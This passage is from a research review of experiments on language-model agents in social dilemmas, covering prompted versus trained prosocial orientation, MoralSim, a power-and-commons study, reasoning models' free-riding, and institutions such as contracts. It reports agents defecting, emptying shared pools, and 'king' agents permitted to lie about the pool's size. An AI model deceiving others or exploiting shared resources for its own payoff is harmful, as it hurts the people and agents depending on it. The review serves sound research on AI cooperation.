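Tennant and colleagues argue that an explicit reward is more transparent than the usual practice of training on human ratings, which leaves the values implicit. Anyone can read the formula and see the goal, but the formula doesn't reveal what the model learns, as the swapped names showed. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* concedes that fine-tuning changes behaviour less transparently than a prompt does. A prompt leaves a readable record of what the agent was told, though not of how the model interpreted it.

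The evidence is mixed on whether trained behavior transfers to new games, which should be the main advantage of training. The rule against defecting on cooperators carried over well to similar games. But the selfish version of GPT-4o, which never returned cooperation in its training game, returned a share in the trust game more than half the time. On this evidence, prompts transfer no worse than training. Phelps and Russell's short character descriptions changed GPT-3.5's play in the expected direction in two different games.

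Prompts can also bring out abilities that training has left unused. In *SODE*, Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026) found that models trained to reason at length tended to pursue immediate payoffs in repeated prisoner's dilemmas. A brief reminder to maximise the total payoff over all rounds made several of them more likely to cooperate conditionally. The researchers also warn that average scores, the usual measure in this research, can hide whether a model cooperates because it reciprocates or because it never retaliates, a concern that applies to trained and prompted models alike.

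There is little sign so far that training on a narrow task damages a model's other abilities. GPT-4o's accuracy on short factual questions stayed about the same after fine-tuning. It also resisted attempts to bypass its safety rules better, showed less social bias, and was less likely to refuse harmless requests that sounded dangerous. Those tests didn't cover long conversations or complex work. Tennant and colleagues limited how far their models drifted from the original during training, but didn't test their models' general abilities afterwards. Training also changed their models' choices in prompts without payoffs, so some side effects are likely, at least in models that small.

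A fair comparison would give two copies of a model that can already play the game the same orientation, one through training and the other through its prompt. The first would train on its own points plus half its partner's, with payoffs, action names and table layout changing every round. The second would only read that weight in its prompt. Both would then be tested on payoffs neither had seen, including the one-off prisoner's dilemma with a temptation of 5 points, where a weight of one half favours defecting against a known cooperator but cooperating with a known defector. A model that had learned always to cooperate would get the first case wrong, and one that had learned to reciprocate would get both wrong. If only the trained copy got both right, that would be good evidence that training can instil a weight where a prompt can't.

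## Whether the orientation holds under cost, power and further reasoning

Games that pressure an agent to abandon its orientation should distinguish the preference view from the role view better than easy games do. If the orientation is a preference that gives weight to others' payoffs, it should give way only past a threshold set by the payoffs, while a role should give way to any stronger cue in the prompt. But most researchers who have applied pressure tested agents' default behaviour without inducing an orientation, so their results are only indirect evidence about prosocial prompts.

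### Moral choices that cost money

Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues (2025), in *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge*, adapted GovSim into a two-player simulation called MoralSim. The model plays John, and his counterpart Kate is a program that always cooperates or always defects. They play a repeated prisoner's dilemma or public goods game, either in a neutral version or in one of three stories:

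- Two rival AI companies can respect users' privacy or violate it for profit.
- Two makers of a household cleaner, which they advertise as environmentally safe, can keep it safe or save money.
- Two business partners have signed a contract to report their earnings truthfully and pool them.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the players might share a market of 88 customers, each worth 1 unit of profit. If both behave well, they get 44 each. If only one cheats, it gets 66 and the other gets 22. If both cheat, the market shrinks to 60 and they get 30 each. In the public goods game, each player decides how much of a required amount to pay into a pool. Half of the runs add a survival risk, where a player who earns less than 20 in any month goes bankrupt and the run ends.

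Backmann and colleagues ran all 32 combinations five times with each of nine models and gave the models no explicit goal. Their morality score is the share of rounds in which the model cooperated or, in the public goods game, the share of the required amount it paid. They trained a statistical model to predict the scores from the factors and measured how much worse its predictions became when they shuffled each factor. The middle columns of the table give each factor's share of this loss in accuracy (with the three stories added together), and $R^2$ is the share of the variation in scores the statistical model could predict.

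| Model | Score, neutral | Score, moral stories | Game | Story | Opponent | Survival risk | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 33% | 76% | 24% | 67% | 8% | 2% | 0.83 |
| GPT-4o | 20% | 68% | 26% | 57% | 15% | 2% | 0.55 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 34% | 56% | 28% | 21% | 37% | 14% | 0.72 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 20% | 49% | 53% | 42% | 9% | −3% | 0.26 |
| o3-mini | 20% | 47% | 36% | 44% | 9% | 11% | 0.62 |
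| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18% | 30% | 62% | 18% | 20% | 0% | 0.68 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 6% | 23% | 28% | 46% | 23% | 3% | 0.46 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1% | 15% | 31% | 39% | 22% | 8% | 0.87 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 8% | 34% | 41% | 17% | 7% | 0.51 |

The stories raised every model's score, but no model acted morally throughout. For six of the nine models, the story mattered more than any other factor. All nine scored lower in the prisoner's dilemma than in the public goods game. They also scored lower when they could go bankrupt.

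The payoffs allow a sharper test than these averages. The next table gives GPT-4o's scores without survival risk and how much weight an altruist would have to put on the other player's payoff to cooperate. The weights are calculated from the published prompts, for a market of 88.

| Game and opponent | Weight needed | Privacy | Cleaner | Contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma, cooperates | 1 | 40% | 62% | 100% |
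| Prisoner's dilemma, defects | 0.22 | 75% | 80% | 7% |
| Public goods, cooperates | 1 | 99% | 99% | 100% |
| Public goods, defects | 1 | 59% | 91% | 100% |

In the privacy and cleaner versions of the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini all cooperated more with a constant defector than with a constant cooperator. An altruist who gives the other player's payoff a weight between 0.22 and 1 should play this way, and most writers wouldn't portray a decent executive doing so. But in the contract story, which had the same payoffs, GPT-4o did the opposite, and no fixed weight can produce both patterns.

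Concern for outsiders doesn't explain the difference either, because most models behaved best in the contract story, where cheating harms only the partner. In the privacy story it harms users, and in the cleaner story it harms the environment. Backmann and colleagues suggest that the relationship matters, since the players are partners in the contract story and competitors in the other two. The signed promise could also explain the better behavior, since an unenforced agreement was enough to make most default agents cooperate in Huang and colleagues' experiments.

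The public goods game is a poor test of concern for the group because contributions aren't multiplied. In all three stories, the players' payments are pooled and split equally, so when one player pays 50, that player loses 25, the other gains 25, and their joint earnings don't change. Backmann and colleagues acknowledge that this gives neither the individual nor the group an incentive to contribute. GPT-4o still reported all its earnings when its partner reported none, which looks like obedience to the contract. In the prisoner's dilemma, where the prompt lists "report zero earnings" as an option, it almost always stopped reporting truthfully with such a partner. Backmann and colleagues think that listing the option may make defection seem legitimate.

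The risk of bankruptcy changed some models' behaviour abruptly, even with an opponent that always cooperated. In the contract version of the prisoner's dilemma, o3-mini's score fell from 100% to 0%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's fell from 100% to 2% in the privacy version and from 95% to 17% in the cleaner version. In a market of 88, cooperating with this opponent brings in 44, above the bankruptcy limit of 20, and even being cheated leaves 22. The danger was greater in smaller markets, and Claude couldn't be sure that its opponent would keep cooperating. Still, the word "bankrupt" seems to have had more effect than the actual risk.

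Overall, the MoralSim results favour the role view over a fixed weight, because behaviour changed with the story while the payoffs stayed the same. Small changes of wording didn't matter in the same way. Paraphrasing the prompts in two of the combinations changed the scores of GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 by only about 2 percentage points on average. The main confound is that the stories differ in morally relevant ways, and a person with stable values might also treat a contract differently from a rivalry. Within the prisoner's dilemma, the weight needed to cooperate also changed together with the opponent's behaviour, so a response to the payoffs is hard to tell from a response to how the opponent acted. (The size of the market varied from month to month too, but the scores are averages over the months.)

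### One agent with more power

People often behave worse when they have power over others. Borah (2026), in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, tested whether language models do too, using a design that James Cox, Elinor Ostrom and James Walker had tried on people in 2011. Four copies of a model share a pool of $120 for twelve rounds. Whatever they leave doubles, up to $120, but the pool collapses if they leave less than $12. If agent $i$ takes $z_i$ from a pool of $P$, it earns

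$$\pi_i = \frac{z_i}{3} + \frac{P - \sum_j z_j}{4}.$$

Taking one dollar therefore earns an agent 33 cents but lowers each agent's share of the remainder by 25 cents. The agent gains 8 cents net, and the other three lose 75 cents in total. The group earns most, $1,440 over the whole game, if nobody takes anything.

Borah compared four versions of the game. In the first, four equal citizens each take up to $30 a round at the same time. In the second, three workers choose first, and a boss sees their choices before taking up to $30. In the third, three peasants choose first, and a king can then take everything they leave. The fourth is the same as the third, except that the king tells the peasants the size of the pool before they choose and can lie about it. The table gives the share of five runs that lasted all twelve rounds.

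| Model | Equal citizens | Boss | King | King who can lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| o3 | 100% | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| o4-mini | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Borah tested five more models. Compared with equal citizens, the survival rate across all eleven models was 34.5% lower with a boss, 72.7% lower with a king and 87.3% lower with a king who could lie. The $30 limit made a large difference. For the six models above, the pool lasted 8.2 rounds on average with a boss and 4.5 with a king.

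A fixed weight doesn't easily explain these results, because a dollar taken has the same immediate effect on everyone's earnings in all four versions. Selfishness doesn't explain the fastest collapses either. GPT-4o-mini's king took about $73 in the first round, which earned it only $6 more than taking nothing would have. Taking nothing would have let the pool refill and earned the king much more in later rounds. When Borah tested GPT-4o-mini outside the game, it chose a sustainable amount every time, and all six models picked the more profitable long-term plan in over 90% of questions. Like Llama-3-70B in the fishery, GPT-4o-mini was able to choose sustainable amounts but didn't do so in the game.

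The word "king" could have prompted the model to play a tyrant, so Borah replaced the titles with labels such as "Agent D". GPT-4o-mini still emptied the pool almost at once, and GPT-4o still sustained it. This counts against the simplest form of the role view, in which a title is enough to change behaviour. But the prompt continued to describe an agent with the right to take everything, which may itself suggest a role.

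To study motives, Borah took 360 samples of the agents' written reasoning, ten for each combination of model, unequal game and position. Two people labelled each sample prosocial if it considered joint outcomes or others' welfare, and individualistic if it aimed at the agent's own payoff. They agreed closely (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.86). These labels measure social value orientation, whereas Saponara and colleagues induced it by putting an angle in the prompt and observed what changed. The table gives the share of prosocial reasoning in three of the six models.

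| Model | Workers / boss | Peasants / king | Peasants / king who can lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88% / 78% | 87% / 90% | 88% / 50% |
| o3 | 68% / 83% | 62% / 78% | 50% / 14% |
| GPT-5 | 90% / 80% | 35% / 25% | 31% / 0% |

GPT-4o-mini and o4-mini gave mostly individualistic reasons in both positions. Borah concludes that leaders reason less prosocially than subordinates in most models, but the figures for o3 show the reverse in two of the three games, and the pattern is clear only when the king can lie. The samples are also small, and some of these percentages may rest on fewer than ten, since ten samples can't produce a figure like 88%.

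The last round is a better guide to motives than the labels. In Borah's simulation, SovSim, unlike in GovSim, the agents know which round is the last and share whatever remains in the pool afterwards. An agent that puts even a third as much weight on the others' average payoff as on its own should therefore take nothing in that round. GPT-4o, playing the king, had taken about $15 a round until then, often citing sustainability. In the last round it took about $75, after noting that sustainability no longer mattered and that its goal was to maximise its own payoff. This earned it an extra $6.25 and cost each peasant $18.75.

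The king's earlier restraint was hardly generous. In one run, the peasants took $12 each and left $84, so the king could have taken $24 without shrinking the next round's pool. Taking $15 instead lowered its earnings by only 75 cents a round. Much of the reasoning that the annotators labelled prosocial may therefore have been sensible planning to keep the next round's pool full.

Equal citizens seem to have done the same. Llama's groups always earned $920 in total, which is what four agents get by taking $15 each for eleven rounds and $30 each in the last. In that last round, they earned $10 each, but could have earned $30 each by taking nothing.

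Borah's results therefore favour the foresight view, at least for the models that preserved the pool, since their restraint ended when planning no longer required it. They can't show whether an induced orientation would hold once a model has power, because none of the prompts included an orientation. The experiment could easily be extended by giving the king an SVO angle. If the king averages the others' payoffs, any angle above 18.4° should stop it from taking anything in the last round.

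Instructions to play a different role also put pressure on an orientation. Singh (2026), in *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?*, found that models trained with moral rewards resisted contrary role instructions better than untrained models did. The difference was clearest in the largest model tested but did not appear in every case. This result gives the training view some support.

### Reasoning models as free-riders

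If agents overuse a commons because they plan badly, more reasoning should reduce overuse. In a public goods game, more reasoning could lower contributions, because a selfish player who calculates correctly contributes nothing.

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven copies of a model play fifteen rounds of such a game. Each round, every agent received 20 tokens and joined one of two groups, each with its own common pot, where contributions were multiplied by 1.6. In one group, members could also spend tokens to reward or punish each other. A reward token gave the recipient 1 token, and a punishment token took away 3. If all seven joined the same group, a contributed token returned 0.23 tokens to each of them, so the contributor lost 0.77 and the others gained 1.37 in total. The prompts included no goal or norm.

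| Model | Average contribution (of 20) | Contributed 5 or less | Earnings per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 0% | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 30% | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0% | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 7% | 43.7 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% | 43.5 |
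| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% | 39.8 |

The top four models answer without a long hidden chain of reasoning, and each contributed more than any of the reasoning models below them. In the earlier human experiment that inspired the study, the average contribution was 18.3.

The comparison doesn't isolate reasoning, though, because the two groups of models also differ in age, size and other training. The only direct comparison is between the three settings of o3-mini, where contributions rose with more reasoning. That result is also uncertain, because Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues could afford only one run at high effort and one of o1-preview. In the high-effort run, the agents swung between cooperating and defecting, and they earned less than the 40 tokens a round that the researchers calculate for a group in which nobody contributes.

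The agents' explanations suggest that some of the cooperation by ordinary models may come from a failure to notice the dilemma. In one round, o1-mini argued correctly that contributing nothing would maximise its own payoff in a group without sanctions. Llama-3.3-70B contributed all 20 tokens to maximise the project's earnings "and, by extension, my own payoff". That is a mistake if we consider only the common pot, since each token it contributed returned it less than a quarter of a token. It also hoped that others would reward it, which could have made contributing worthwhile. If some models did miss the dilemma, better reasoning removed an error that happened to benefit the group, rather than corrupting a concern for others.

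MoralSim gives some support to the same trend. The reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B had the two lowest scores, and DeepSeek-V3, which is closely related to R1, scored somewhat higher than R1. But o3-mini scored higher than both V3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which ran without extended reasoning.

*The Curse of Rationality in Dynamic Public Goods Games* (2026) uses a game in which a group must contribute for some time before anyone gets a return. Qwen2.5-7B, which the researchers chose for its reasoning ability, tended to free-ride and never got its group past the unprofitable phase. Llama3-8B, which they describe as more intuitive, reached the profitable phase. The researchers conclude that intelligence doesn't guarantee cooperation, but a comparison of two models from different companies can't show that reasoning caused the difference. The experiment gives clearer evidence that communication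 matters, since promises of specific amounts greatly increased cooperation while vague slogans did little.

Both studies weaken the view that foresight explains cooperation in general. Foresight helps when a selfish agent benefits from restraint, as in the fishery, but it can't give that agent a reason to contribute when free-riding earns it more. Neither study shows how reasoning affects an agent that has been told to care about others.

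### Reasoning with an induced orientation

The closest experiment on that question uses a bargaining game. In *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors*, Yadav, Lan and colleagues (2025) told agents to be greedy, fair or selfless and had them divide $10. One agent proposed a split, and the other accepted it or asked for a new offer, for up to five rounds. The researchers combined these instructions with five ways of reasoning, from none to thinking through both players' beliefs, desires and intentions. They ran 2,700 games with six models, including two reasoning models.

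Agents told to be greedy opened with a greedy strategy in 896 of 899 games, and agents told to be selfless opened with a generous one in 740 of 899. Greedy proposers ended up with 60% to 64% of the money on average, but the researchers had expected them to demand at least 70%. They suspect that the models' training in cooperation softens extreme roles. The result is evidence that a role doesn't always produce exaggerated behavior, though the 70% figure is only the researchers' own estimate of how greedy people behave.

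The instructions also had a larger and more reliable effect than the reasoning methods. Opening offers from greedy and selfless agents were about 0.6 points further from the expected range than those from fair agents, while changing the reasoning method made a difference of at most 0.16 points. Most of the reasoning effects disappeared when Yadav and colleagues accounted for their simulations not being fully independent.

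That is mildly encouraging for anyone who hopes a prosocial prompt will survive further reasoning. But the main analysis estimates the effects of instructions and reasoning separately, so it can't show whether selfless agents became less generous when they reasoned more. An ultimatum game also isn't a social dilemma, because each dollar one player gives up goes to the other, and the group loses only if they fail to agree. No published experiment appears to vary both the amount of reasoning and a prosocial instruction in a commons or public goods game. Saponara and colleagues used the most finely graded prompts, but they switched reasoning off.

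Such an experiment would separate the views well. If a prompt sets a weight, more reasoning should make the agent follow that weight more exactly, so it should cooperate more when the weight is above the threshold and less when it is below. For example, if longer reasoning halved the noise $\tau$ of the earlier noisy altruist in the 3/0/4/1 prisoner's dilemma from 0.5 to 0.25, an agent with no weight on its partner's payoff would cooperate 2% of the time instead of 12%, while one with a weight of one half would go from 73% to 88%. If longer reasoning made both agents more selfish, the prompt would have given them a way of behaving that reasoning could weaken.

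## Whether prosocial agents survive among selfish ones

An agent that works for one user will often meet agents whose users gave them different instructions. A prosocial orientation that helps a group when everyone shares it may then just make its holder easy to exploit. In the one-off 3/0/4/1 prisoner's dilemma, an altruist above its threshold cooperates even with a known defector and gets 0 points to the defector's 4, whereas an inequity-averse agent defects.

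In a shared fishery, neither tolerating a selfish agent nor matching its catch works well. Suppose one of five agents takes 30 tons a month from a full lake. If the other four were altruists, they could keep the lake full by taking 5 tons each. The group would have perfect survival and efficiency scores, but the greedy agent would catch six times as much as each of the others, for an equality score of 60%. If the other four insisted on equal catches and also asked for 30 tons each, the lake would be empty in a month. This retaliation would hurt everyone, unlike in a two-player game, where it hurts only the defector.

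### A greedy newcomer

In their newcomer experiment, Piatti and colleagues had four GPT-4o agents with ordinary prompts play for three months, then added a selfish fifth agent that knew nothing of the group's history.

| Measure | Five ordinary agents | Four ordinary agents and a greedy newcomer |
|---|---|---|
| Survival rate | 53.3% | 33.3% |
| Months survived | 9.3 | 6.6 |
| Catch per agent | 66.0 | 34.8 |
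| Efficiency | 55.0% | 31.3% |
| Equality | 94.4% | 71.7% |
| Over-usage | 10.8% | 15.7% |

With 15 runs in each column, the fall in the survival rate amounts to three runs and could be chance. The halved catch and the fall in equality are harder to attribute to chance. The newcomer's joining three months late lowers equality by itself, but only to about 96% if everyone takes 10 tons a month. A bigger complication is that GPT-4o usually ruined the pasture and the river even without a newcomer. If the four original agents did so before the newcomer arrived, the newcomer would catch nothing, and equality could be at most 80% even if the newcomer wasn't greedy.

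Some groups persuaded the newcomer to take less. In one run that Piatti and colleagues describe, it took a large catch in its first month and much less after the others had talked to it about sustainable limits. The four DeepSeek-V3 agents corrected a GPT-4o-mini agent in much the same way. But a selfish newcomer may change course without starting to care about its neighbours, simply because the group has told it how to earn more. If the others take 10 tons each from a full lake, it can take the remaining 60 tons once, or 10 tons a month for nine months, for a total of 90.

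GovSim has no fines, so talk was also the group's only tool, but the agents rarely used it to punish. Piatti and colleagues had GPT-4-turbo classify remarks from their more successful models in ordinary runs. It classified 54% as negotiation, 45% as information, and only 1% under a category that covers both excuses and punishment.

None of the four established agents was told to be prosocial, so the experiment shows how fragile GPT-4o's default cooperation was, but not whether agents told to be altruistic would have resisted the newcomer.

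### Strategies written in advance

Studies in which models write a whole strategy before play begins give better evidence on how prosocial instructions fare against selfish ones. In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for a 1,000-round prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The model described each strategy in ordinary language, and GPT-4o turned the description into a program. For each model and style of prompt, the researchers collected 25 programs for each of the three attitudes and played them all against each other.

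How often the cooperative programs cooperated depended on their opponents. With the basic prompt, GPT-4o's cooperative programs cooperated in practically every round with each other but in only 37% of rounds with aggressive programs, slightly less than the 42% for its neutral programs. Both kinds usually opened with cooperation and then played something like tit for tat. Claude's programs often compared their own running total with the opponent's, as an inequity-averse agent would. But in a game this long, a selfish player also has good reason to retaliate, as does an altruist hoping to restore its partner's cooperation, so we can't tell from the programs which preference, if any, they reflect.

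The table gives the average points per round that GPT-4o's programs earned in each pairing.

| Pairing | First program's points | Second program's points |
|---|---|---|
| Aggressive and cooperative | 2.09 | 1.55 |
| Aggressive and neutral | 2.26 | 1.55 |
| Two aggressive | 1.81 | 1.81 |
| Two cooperative | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Cooperative and neutral | 2.99 | 2.99 |
| Two neutral | 2.99 | 2.99 |

An aggressive program beats a cooperative one in a direct match, 2.09 to 1.55. However, the cooperative program earns 3 points a round when it plays another cooperative program, so the better attitude depends on which other programs are playing.

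Willis and colleagues simulated this with a Moran process, a standard model of evolution in a small population. Each of twelve players has an attitude and plays all the others, drawing a random program from that attitude's set for every match. The simulation then copies one player, chosen with probability proportional to its total payoff, and the copy replaces a random player. This repeats until only one attitude is left.

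The payoffs show where the balance lies. In a population of eight aggressive players and four others, an aggressive player meets seven of its own kind and four others, and averages

$$\frac{7 \times 1.81 + 4 \times 2.175}{11} \approx 1.94,$$

where 2.175 is its average against the other two attitudes. Each of the others averages $(8 \times 1.55 + 3 \times 2.99)/11$, which is also 1.94. With fewer than eight aggressive players, the others do better, and with more than eight, they do worse. The same calculation for Claude's programs gives a balance between ten and eleven, because Claude's aggressive programs earned only about 1.4 points a round against the other two attitudes.

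Unconditional cooperators would have no such protection. One constant defector among eleven cooperators would average 5 points a round, while the cooperators would average 2.7. Defectors would still score higher than cooperators no matter how many defectors there were.

The next table gives the share of 100 simulations that ended with only aggressive players, for two of the three prompt styles. If attitude made no difference to payoffs, the share would be 33% from an equal start and 67% from a start with eight aggressive players. "Noise" means that each move had a 10% chance of being reversed.

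| Model and prompt | Equal start | Eight of twelve aggressive | Equal start, noise | Eight of twelve, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, basic | 14% | 66% | 16% | 59% |
| GPT-4o, with self-criticism | 19% | 49% | 28% | 63% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, basic | 4% | 36% | 15% | 41% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with self-criticism | 16% | 50% | 37% | 60% |

Aggression usually died out from an equal start, and GPT-4o's 66% from the biased start is what the calculation predicts. Noise generally helped the aggressive players. Willis and colleagues suggest that noise hides exploitation, because a defection may have been an accident. For Claude with self-criticism, every pairing of attitudes earned between about 1.9 and 2.3 points with noise, so the explanation may simply be that luck largely decided which attitude took over.

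After GPT-4o listed faults in its strategies and rewrote them, its aggressive programs did better, mainly because they cooperated more. Their earnings against cooperative programs rose from 2.09 to 2.57 points a round, and the cooperative programs also gained. The "aggressive" programs therefore did best when they behaved less aggressively, which is reassuring for the group but makes the label a poor guide to behaviour.

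### From pairs to groups of 64

Tit for tat works in a pair because a player can direct its retaliation at whoever defected, which isn't possible in a large anonymous group. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with newer models: Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini. Each model wrote 512 "Collective" and 512 "Selfish" strategies for each of three games, then turned them into programs. To avoid depending on one word, the prompts for Collective strategies used "altruistic", "benevolent", "collective" and "prosocial" equally often, and those for Selfish strategies also used four synonyms.

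All three games last 20 rounds, and players learn only how many others cooperated in the previous round.

- In the public goods game, a contribution of 1 doubles and the whole group shares it equally.
- In the collective risk game, everyone receives 2 if at least half the players give up 1, and nobody receives it otherwise.
- In the common-pool game, a player takes either a restrained amount or twice as much from a stock that regrows. If everyone takes the larger amount from a full stock, nothing is left.

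The researchers first ran every program through all 5,461 possible histories of a seven-round game with three opponents. In the public goods game, Collective strategies written by Claude and GPT cooperated in 68% and 67% of histories, and Gemini's in 39%. The rule "cooperate if at least one other player did" would cooperate in 75%, and "cooperate only if all three others did" in 25%. Even strategies written to be altruistic were mostly conditional in this game, and Gemini's had the strictest conditions. The Selfish strategies cooperated in 8% to 14% of histories.

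Collective strategies cooperated more readily in the collective risk game, in 70% to 91% of cases, and this was often wasteful. In a group of four, two contributors are enough. They earn 2 each and the other two earn 3 each, for a total of 10, compared with 8 if all four contribute. An altruist that could tell who else was contributing would sometimes hold back, but these players couldn't talk or take turns.

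To simulate selection, Willis and colleagues imagined 512 users, each with a model and an attitude. In every generation, the users' agents play in random groups. Each user then looks at one other user, chosen at random, and switches to that user's model and attitude with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\pi_{\text{other}} - \pi_{\text{own}})}},$$

where the payoffs $\pi$ run from 0 to 1. A user switches half the time when the two payoffs are equal, and at most 73% of the time when the other user did better. Small random changes keep every type available. The table has the averages at the end of 2,000 generations, over 100 runs. Welfare is 0% at the worst possible total payoff and 100% at the best.

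| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Common pool | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

In groups of 64, users with Selfish GPT-5.4 Mini agents made up 65% of the population in the public goods game and 80% in the collective risk game. In the common-pool game, Selfish Claude agents were the most common at 38%, then Selfish GPT at 29%. In groups of four, 43% of users in the common-pool game ended up with Collective Gemini agents and 41% with Selfish Gemini ones. Gemini's strategies did well in that game in any mixture when groups were small, so the 91% welfare was due at least as much to sensible management of the stock as to prosocial orientation.

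Willis and colleagues attribute the better results in small groups to group selection. If half the users are Collective, one in 16 random groups of four consists only of Collective users and can do very well, whereas a group of 64 would almost never be all Collective. But group selection can't be the whole explanation. In the four-player public goods game, a contributor gets back only half of what it puts in, so it loses half a point a round compared with keeping it, whatever group it is in. Random grouping gives everyone the same chance of generous partners, so unconditional contributors would still earn less on average.

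The Collective strategies probably survive because they are conditional. In a group of four, a single free-rider can make the others stop contributing, which gives it a reason to contribute. That reason is weaker in a group of 64, where one more free-rider hardly changes the count that the others see. Gemini's Collective strategies, the strictest of the three, were the most common Collective type in the public goods game with four players.

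These results depend on the strong assumption that users care only about their own payoffs and copy whoever earns more. The outcome was sensitive to how strongly payoffs influence copying, although larger groups remained riskier. The models were also small and inexpensive, and they ran with little reasoning.

### Mixed norms and mixed relations

Agents that choose their moves as they go can adjust to their neighbours, so mixed groups of them might do better than fixed programs. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2026), Gupta, Zhong and colleagues varied how many agents in a fishery started with altruistic beliefs, creating groups that were all altruistic, all selfish or mixed. An altruistic agent might begin with "Preserve the lake for future generations" and a selfish one with "Maximize your catch while the fish are abundant".

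Nobody told the agents how their actions led to payoffs. Each agent chose how much effort to put into fishing, had to eat a fixed amount every round, and could give up some of its own resources to punish another agent. Agents also saw how well some others were doing and voted on a shared norm. A run ended when the fish stock collapsed, the first agent starved, or 50 rounds had passed.

The initial mix of beliefs accounted for only about 2% of the variation in survival time, whether fish grew back slowly or quickly. The choice among seven models accounted for 6% when growth was slow and 28% when it was fast. When growth was slow, altruistic groups of Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o agents tended to last longer than selfish ones. When growth was fast, groups of smaller models often lasted longer if they started out selfish, because altruists, who were told to spare the lake, sometimes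 caught so little that they starved even with nobody exploiting them.

Shared rules had a clearer effect. With three of the models, Gupta and colleagues removed the vote, the information about others' success, or both. Groups with neither lasted 16 rounds on average, and groups that only saw each other's success lasted 18. Groups that only voted lasted 27 rounds, compared with about 23 for groups with both (a figure implied by the published averages). Among the groups that only voted, those that began selfish lasted longest, at 38 rounds. This suggests that the agents could agree on a workable limit even when they began selfish. But Gupta and colleagues don't report how much the altruists and the selfish agents in a mixed group each caught, so altruists could have been exploited in groups that survived for a long time.

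Shen and colleagues also mixed friendly and hostile relations, but every relation in their fishery was mutual and known to everyone. They therefore did not test the case that matters here, in which an agent is well disposed towards another that is hostile in return. Their results also suggest caution about adding any social description. In 11 of 12 comparisons in groups of three, agents told that all their relations were neutral had lower sustainability scores than agents told nothing about their relations. Some of the harm from hostile descriptions may therefore come from mentioning relations at all.

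### Institutions for selfish agents

If prosocial agents do badly among selfish ones, designers could change the rules so that selfish agents cooperate too. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, make this case. They object that a prosocial prompt or training method works only if users or developers choose to apply it, and that pressure to earn more will tend to remove it. They compared several institutions, which they call mechanisms, in four social dilemmas:

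- a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0
- a public goods game with three players
- a trust game in which one player decides whether to invest while the other decides whether to share the returns
- the traveler's dilemma, in which two players each name a price from $2 to $5, both receive the lower price, and the higher bidder then pays $2 to the lower one

Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash (with and without reasoning), GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B played in every combination. Without any institution, all of them except GPT-4o, including the two that don't use extended reasoning, defected in almost every one-off game. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time, but only about 20% in the public goods game.

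That finding is limited evidence about the models' default behaviour, because Tewolde and colleagues instructed every model to maximise its own points, and defecting is the correct way to do that in a one-off dilemma. GPT-4o may not have cooperated out of kindness, since it sometimes identified the better action and then randomised to "stay unpredictable".

The institutions worked as follows.

In the repeated game, the same players have an 80% chance of meeting again after each round. If defecting once makes the other player defect forever, a player in this prisoner's dilemma does better by cooperating whenever that chance is above 50%.

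In the reputation setting, players meet new partners each round and see each partner's record. One version shows only what the partner did, and a fuller one also shows how that partner's earlier partners had behaved.

Mediation lets players hand their decision to a mediator whose plan is public. A good plan for the prisoner's dilemma is to cooperate if both players delegate and, if only one does, to defect for that player. Delegating is then safe, because a defector can't exploit a player who delegated.

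With contracts, players agree on payments that depend on their actions. If a defector has to pay a cooperator 1.5 points, exploiting a cooperator earns 1.5 points instead of 3, while mutual cooperation earns 2. A cooperator who meets a defector also gets 1.5, more than the 1 point from mutual defection. Each player therefore does better by cooperating, whatever the other does.

The models had to propose the mediators and contracts themselves and then vote on them. The table gives their average payoffs over the four games, scaled so that 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 the payoff when everyone cooperates. For the last column, Tewolde and colleagues simulated a society in which models that earn more than average become more common and the others less common.

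| Institution | All models equally common | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.32 | not measured |
| Reputation, fuller record | 0.23 | not measured |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

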